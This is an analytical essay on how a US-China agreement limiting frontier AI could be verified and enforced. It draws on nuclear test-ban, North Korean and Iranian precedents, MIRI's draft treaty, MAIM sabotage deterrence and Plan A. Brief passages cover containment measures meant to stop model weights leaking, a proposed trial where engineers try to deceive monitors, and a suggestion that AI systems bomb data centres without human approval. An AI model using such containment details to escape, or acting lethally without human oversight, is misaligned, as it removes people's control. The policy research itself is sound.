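A state gives up less by agreeing to declare large runs than by accepting a cap. But a leading state that expects a short lead to become a lasting monopoly has no reason to warn its rival by declaring a run.

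### The quarrel over test-ban inspections

Daley's historical example is the failure to ban underground nuclear tests in 1963. Each inspection would have reassured the inspecting side and also given it a chance to spy. American government documents and a chronology in Time show that the two sides had argued for years about how many inspections to allow annually.

| Date | The West asked for | The Soviet Union offered |
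|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | Up to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8–10 | 2–3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 3 |

Khrushchev often said that more than three inspections a year would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. To meet this concern, President Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable security rules while inspectors travelled, provided they could confirm they had reached the right place (Kennedy (1963), *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*). He also conceded that a suspicious tremor might come from the site of a secret defence installation, and hoped the two sides could find an arrangement for such cases.

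Part of the gap came from a misunderstanding. Soviet officials thought that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered two to four inspections during an informal conversation without an interpreter. Dean insisted that the figure was eight to ten.

The negotiators also considered sealed automatic earthquake detectors, known as "black boxes", which would have revealed less than inspectors but left more doubt about whether a tremor was an explosion. The Soviet Union offered three sites. Kennedy replied that these were outside the main earthquake zones, so detectors there would do little to help tell earthquakes from explosions. His science adviser thought inspections would be necessary even with the boxes, because Americans knew too little about Soviet earthquakes.

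By April 1963, Khrushchev wanted to settle the number of inspections before the procedures, and the West wanted the reverse. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, raised the idea of a quota covering several years. A quota of 35 inspections over five years, instead of seven each year, would let a government use ten in a suspicious year and fewer in a quiet one.

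In July Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections. The two countries and Britain then agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, a ban that needed no inspectors on anyone's territory. The US Senate approved that treaty by 80 votes to 19, and underground testing continued.

Fear of spying may not have been the only reason for the Soviet position. When the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961, one of its negotiators said that the United States was ahead and that Moscow could not let it keep the advantage. A state that is behind may resist inspections because it dislikes the limits they would enforce.

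### Devices that answer one question

One way around the trade-off is to build a device that checks one fact and reveals nothing else, like the missile-plant sensor of 1987. Harack and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI, in which inspectors would install narrow-purpose devices in data centres and send sensitive checks to a separate data centre that both sides had verified. Even under pessimistic assumptions, they think governments could verify rules on data-centre AI this way within a few years, with a serious effort.

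The idea has supporters in both the United States and China. An article in Lawfare argues that cryptography would let the two countries check each other's compliance without revealing their secrets. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's security centre in Beijing, Dong writes that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

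Researchers have so far tested only parts of such a system, for example power sensors on single chips, and the neutral data centre is still a proposal.

Even a working device may reveal more than its designers intend. The hashes from a network tap don't reveal the underlying data, but the number sent per minute could show how busy a site is. Detailed power readings could be a bigger risk, because a rival could store them and analyse them again years later with better AI. Tests of whether a device catches cheating don't measure what else it reveals, so governments would also need skilled teams to try to extract secrets from the inspectors' data.

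Some leaks would not matter. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that frontier companies in both countries probably already know the general relationships between compute, data and a model's abilities, so publishing such figures would be unlikely to change the balance between the two countries. That argument covers industry-wide knowledge, but not a company's weights or newest methods.

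States could also have a third party carry out the inspections and report only whether a state is complying. Coe and Vaynman think this could remove the trade-off in principle, but only if both sides trust the third party to report violations and to keep spies out. The CIA's use of UN inspections in Iraq gives China a reason to doubt that a third party would keep spies out.

### First steps both sides might accept

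*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to find common ground. A group of Chinese and Western researchers wrote it, and the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that promotes international cooperation on AI safety, published it on 24 November. The paper starts by turning broad goals, such as "We develop AI responsibly", into concrete claims that someone can check, such as "this data centre did no training run above 10^24 FLOP in November".

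Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary ways to check such claims, one based on oversight, one on proofs and one on infrastructure. They also consider how the two countries could research verification tools that both would trust. They don't present any arrangement as ready for the two governments to adopt, and they write that finding one will take more research and testing, as well as talks with public authorities and industry. On this view, joint work on the tools comes well before any right to enter a data centre.

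*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) also singles out verification as relatively safe for rivals to work on together. Knowing how to build a network tap does little to help anyone train a stronger model.

In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods, in the Joint Verification Experiments. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) uses nuclear history to argue for doing the technical work before a political opening appears, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. A trial like the 1988 experiments could be run for AI on a small cluster, using a model that anyone can already download so that there would be no secret weights to steal. Engineers from each country could try to deceive the other's monitors.

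Other proposals need even less access. Chinese scholars quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China suggest scenario exercises, shared terminology and channels for reporting incidents. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that the two governments share ways of testing models for dangerous abilities. Friedman would add advance notifications and managed visits to declared civilian clusters, along with concessions that either side could reverse. These measures would show whether the two governments can keep small promises, but none would prevent a hidden project.

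Governments would face limits at home too. As Friedman points out, American data centres are private property, their owners could object in court, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. China's government can direct its companies more easily, but it is poorly suited to independent audits and to disclosing work linked to its military.

### Will they stay in?

Inspectors can count 100,000 H100s at a declared site and calculate that a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 29 days if the government expelled the inspectors, but they can't tell whether it plans to expel them. Friedman objects more generally that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule but gives the state no reason to stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and the balance of power change.

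In Coe and Vaynman's model, even a state that wants to overturn the balance of power complies with an arms agreement, because it would probably be caught cheating. An analysis in War on the Rocks finds that states have limited arms in tense periods as well as calm ones. By contrast, Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that no meaningful arms control with China and Russia is possible, because they want to overturn the order that the United States wants to preserve.

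Friedman's objection is harder to answer, because a bargain that suits both sides at first may not suit them later. In the earlier example, a deal became impossible when the chance of successful cheating rose from 10% to 15%. Better algorithms could raise that chance a little every year, even if governments' aims stayed the same. Leaders can also change their aims. Japan abandoned the naval treaties in the 1930s, even though its rivals could still count its battleships.

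A state's refusal of an inspection can be a misleading sign of its intentions, as the Iraqi case shows. For example, other governments might think that a state has a 30% chance of cheating and that a cheater would refuse a given inspection 90% of the time. If honest states would refuse it 60% of the time to protect other secrets, a refusal would raise the estimated chance of cheating only to 39%. If the inspection revealed so little that honest states would refuse it just 5% of the time, a refusal would raise the estimate to 89%. Governments could therefore learn more from a refusal when the inspection is less intrusive.

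## From detection to response

After other governments detect a hidden project, they still have to judge the evidence, consult their allies, choose a response and carry it out. Meanwhile, the violator can keep working. If these four stages take longer than the violator needs to finish, it has little to fear from discovery, however good the monitoring is.

### How long it took with North Korea

By mid-1992, inspectors had samples that contradicted North Korea's plutonium declaration. The table follows the case from there.

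| Stage | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the evidence | The IAEA asked for explanations, then demanded a special inspection on 9 February 1993 | About 7 months |
| Consulting | The agency's board backed the demand and on 1 April reported North Korea to the UN Security Council | 7 weeks |
| Deciding | On 11 May the Security Council called on North Korea to comply | 6 weeks |
| Acting | The United States threatened sanctions and negotiated until North Korea agreed, on 21 October 1994, to freeze its plutonium production | 17 months |

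The whole response took about 27 months, of which consulting and deciding took only three. Meanwhile, in May 1994, North Korea began unloading reactor fuel that held enough plutonium for several more bombs. The freeze also let it keep any plutonium it had already separated.

If governments discovered a 12-month AI project after three months and then moved at this pace, the project would finish about when the agency's board reported it to the Security Council.

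Force can be quicker once governments have decided to use it. In June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites nine days after Israel began its own strikes, as Scher and colleagues recount. But governments had been arguing about Iran's programme since 2002. The UN created its inspection commission for Iraq in 1991, and the bombing campaign that followed Iraq's obstruction of it came seven years later.

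### The deadlines in MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty meant to reduce the early stages to days. A state that suspects another notifies it, and the suspect has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can ask the treaty's Executive Council for a challenge inspection. The suspect must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's approval, and in the meantime officials may watch the site and search anyone who leaves.

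These deadlines add up to six days, enough time for 500,000 hidden H100s to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The Council's deliberations add more time, and the procedure sets no limit on how long they can take.

The Council is also where an inspection is most likely to fail. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and it would approve inspections by consensus, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council's members vote against it within 12 hours. If MIRI's draft adopted that rule, neither country could block an inspection alone.

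The accuser could still act after a veto. The draft lets any party take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes, if there is credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence or is about to. The Council would review these actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues hope that governments will wait for a ruling because the deadlines are short, but admit that no agreement can force them to.

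### Embargoes and sanctions

The table compares the main responses on offer. The times are rough, because nobody has used these measures against a hidden AI project.

| Response | Time to take effect | Effect on the project | Main risk or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation and challenge inspection | Days, if the suspect cooperates | Can confirm it, but doesn't stop it | Exposing an intelligence source |
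| Suspending one's own limits | Weeks to years | None directly | Restarting the race |
| Cutting off chips and equipment | Years | Stops it from growing or replacing chips | Lost sales |
| Sanctions | Months to years | Makes it more expensive to continue | Lost trade |
| Cyber sabotage | Possibly days, if prepared | Delays it | Retaliation |
| Attack on data centres | Hours to days, if prepared | Destroys chips | War |

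MIRI proposes escalating gradually, from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling hardware. Its plan relies heavily on denying chips to countries outside the treaty. This is plausible because chip production depends on so few companies. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and three Korean and American firms dominate high-bandwidth memory. Friedman objects that these companies and their governments have interests of their own and would bargain over exemptions, security guarantees and profits.

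An embargo does little to hinder a project that already has its chips, since most of them would keep working for years. China also makes some of its own chips, and MIRI's supply controls would be strongest if China helped enforce them. The controls are therefore better suited to preventing a third country from starting a project than to stopping China in the middle of one.

Sanctions have a mixed record and tend to be slow. North Korea tested a bomb despite them. Iran accepted limits in 2015, 13 years after the Natanz plant became public. Governments can decide faster if they agree on the penalty in advance, though sanctions still take time to have an effect. Under the "snapback" clause of the 2015 deal, UN sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. Britain, France and Germany used the clause on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned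 a month later.

### Resuming development

The wronged party could also suspend its own limits and start developing AI again. It could do this without anyone's permission and without attacking anyone. But this would restore the race that the treaty was meant to stop, and would help only a party that has kept its skills and chips.

Suppose the leader was L months ahead when both sides stopped. The follower then cheated for D months at s times its earlier pace, and the leader needs Q months after the discovery to get going again. Once exposed, the cheater no longer has to hide and can return to full speed on all its chips. When the leader is back at work, its remaining lead is

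L − s × D − Q.

If a leader has a six-month lead and a rival cheats at half speed for six months, the leader will still be two months ahead if it restarts in one month. The two will be level if restarting takes three months, and the leader will be nine months behind if it takes a year. Restarting is likely to take longer under a stricter treaty.

A party that was behind from the start gains less from catching a violation. If China caught the United States cheating, it would resume AI development with about a seventh of the compute and would be further behind than when it signed.

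One violation could also end the treaty for everyone. MIRI expects that other states would probably try to sabotage a country that dashed for superintelligence. If they had their own chips and doubted that sabotage would work, they might join the race instead, though this would make little sense as a punishment for a government that thinks superintelligence would kill everyone. The post *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* relays the AI Futures Project's view that a complete pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and that the race might then resume in a worse political climate.

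A narrower suspension might do less damage. The wronged party could train models up to the level the cheater had reached, but no further, and both would keep following the other rules. That would cancel some of the cheater's gain, if inspectors could determine what the cheater had built.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed relying on sabotage instead of a treaty. They expect that a state bidding for AI dominance would provoke its rivals to disable the project, and that fear of this could hold every state back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack because they expect devastating retaliation.

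AI deterrence starts from the premise that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage without trying to stop it. Delaney explains in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that the sabotage of a rival's AI projects could begin with cyberattacks and extend to strikes on data centres and their power supply. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics of the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

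According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such a threat requires a red line that states can monitor and have clearly communicated. The state making the threat also needs the means and the will to carry it out. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that a bid for AI dominance, unlike a nuclear attack, is not a clear red line, because it may look like ordinary commercial progress until late. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies the further assumption that rivals can both observe some stage of progress and interrupt it in time to prevent superintelligence.

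A treaty could supply the missing line, because states can agree much more easily on whether one of them has an undeclared cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents than on whether it is seeking dominance. Without such a line, every important decision-maker would have to know about the threat and believe it, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that there is always someone who hasn't been told. The paper also predicts that the arrangement will be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will make dangerous projects smaller.

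### Data centres within a rival's reach

Plan A would write the threat into the treaty by putting most new American data centres in Mongolia and most new Chinese ones in Canada. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, explained the reasoning in July 2026 in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If China had to fire missiles at data centres outside Washington, it could easily start a world war. It could instead seize the ones in Mongolia, where staff would presumably destroy the chips before losing them. The chips would be gone either way, but a seizure would cause fewer deaths and give less reason to escalate. Each side's chips would also need "continue" messages from the other to keep running. Withholding them would be an even less violent way to shut the chips down, but politicians might distrust a technical switch, so the plan uses both methods.

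The host countries might not cooperate. Friedman complains that the plan treats them as merely convenient. Kokotajlo replies that if Canada refused, another country would accept in return for money, access or part ownership. But a host could then seize or destroy the data centres itself, and Kokotajlo expects hard bargaining over who gets that power.

A third AI power would complicate matters further. In his essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson asks where Europe's data centres would go if Europe caught up. If some were within American reach and others within Chinese reach, the United States could not disable them all by itself. It would have to trust China to disable the others, and China and Europe might be working together.

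### Finding the target

Both schemes work best against sites that everyone can already see. The project that Plan A works through in most detail is harder to attack. According to 80,000 Hours, it is an imagined Chinese site underneath a hydroelectric power station, running on smuggled chips. None of those chips would be in Canada or need a message from Washington. An attacker who found the site would still have to reach it without endangering people downstream.

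Plan A relies on such a project being too slow to matter for years, so its threat mainly targets open breakout. MAIM has no declared sites to rely on. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* observes that MAIM requires AI companies' security to be strong enough to keep out terrorists, yet weak enough for rival governments to watch progress and interfere. A company that improved its security against thieves could therefore unintentionally weaken deterrence.

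### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Scher and colleagues cite Iraq in 1998 and Iran in 2010 and 2025 as precedents for sabotage and bombing. Neither country had nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would have governments promise not to retaliate against a limited strike on a forbidden project, but a government that had just broken the treaty's main rule might break this promise too.

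Davidson thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence counts against Plan A. Fear of retaliation keeps nuclear powers from striking first. Under Plan A, the strike is the punishment for cheating, so the same fear would deter countries from punishing a cheater.

A simple calculation shows how much a government might put up with. Let q be its estimate of the chance that the rival's project ends in disaster, E the cost of losing its own data centres, and w the chance that an attack leads to war. Count a disaster and a war as costing 1 each, and assume the attack would certainly stop the project. Attacking is then worthwhile only if

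q > E + w.

If E is 0.1 and w is 0.05, the government would tolerate a 15% risk of disaster. Kokotajlo expects the cost of losing data centres to rise as the economy comes to depend on them. If E reached 0.3, the government would tolerate a 35% risk.

Kokotajlo accepts that this could happen. In one example, a new American president backs companies that say they have found a safe route to superintelligence. Other governments have doubts, but not enough to wreck their own economies, and the United States goes ahead, expecting them not to act. Kokotajlo still prefers this to the present situation, because outsiders would have had years to examine the companies' work. The high cost is also deliberate, to keep governments from destroying data centres over lesser disputes, such as one about tariffs.

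It might not rule out every misuse. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic of the AI Futures Project imagines a scenario in which China depends less on AI chips than the United States does, and so could gain an advantage over the United States by provoking the destruction of both countries' data centres.

### What an attack can't take back

Davidson expects a careful violator to send out copies of its model and new algorithms continually from the start. Under Plan A, data centres would have such narrow connections that a model's parameters would take decades to leak, and guards would search people for storage drives, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). These precautions are meant to contain AI systems, so they would be less reliable if the site's operator wanted to get the model out. A hidden site would have none of them.

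A one-terabyte model fits in the memory of 16 H100s, so two ordinary servers could run a saved copy. Running thousands of copies to do research would take far more chips, and an attack that destroyed the violator's chips could delay that research until they were replaced. But the violator would not have to repeat the training, and even a copy saved halfway through the run would spare it half the work. An attack would therefore achieve the most if it came early, when the evidence is likely to be weakest.

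### Acting on uncertain evidence

A government that attacks an innocent data centre may destroy the treaty it wanted to protect. If it waits for proof, it may lose the chance to act. How sure it should be depends on the response. Let M be the harm from failing to act against a real violation, and F the harm from acting against an innocent state. With p as the chance that the violation is real, acting makes sense when

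p > F / (F + M).

If M is 1, the harm from an unnecessary inspection might be 0.02, so a 2% chance of cheating would justify inspecting. Sanctions would require a 20% chance if the harm from imposing them mistakenly were 0.25, and an attack would require 67% if the harm from a mistaken one were 2. In the earlier example, one alarm meant a 30% chance of cheating and a second independent alarm raised it to 77%. The first alarm would justify an inspection and perhaps sanctions, but an attack would be justified only after the second.

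The faster governments can respond to an alarm, the longer they can spend checking it. If breakout takes 12 months, the first alarm comes five months in and a response takes three months, governments have four months to investigate. If they could respond in one month, they would have six. Approving a list of inspectors and drafting sanctions in advance shortens the response, which gives governments more time to avoid a mistake.

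Sometimes the facts are clear but governments disagree about the danger. In Plan A's scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning while they work. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents argue and threaten each other until they agree on a ban. The critic of the AI Futures Project objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes short of destroying data centres. Radar can detect a missile launch, but warnings about AI would come from experts who often disagree. One of the plan's authors replied that open research and case-by-case bargaining would still improve on what exists now, and invited proposals for a better procedure. MIRI's fixed limits avoid part of this problem because they apply regardless of what anyone thinks of the dangers.

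To prevent hesitation, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That would also remove the last chance to catch an error. Even a monitor with one false alarm per site every three years would produce nearly one a day across 1,000 sites.

A temporary shutdown would be safer. The suspected state would disconnect the chips at the disputed site while inspectors investigated. This would cost an innocent state a few weeks of computing but prevent a guilty one from making progress there. Under the dispute procedure in MIRI's draft, the Executive Council can impose extra restrictions only after finding a violation. Allowing it to order a short shutdown on suspicion would give inspectors time to find out whether a violation had occurred.
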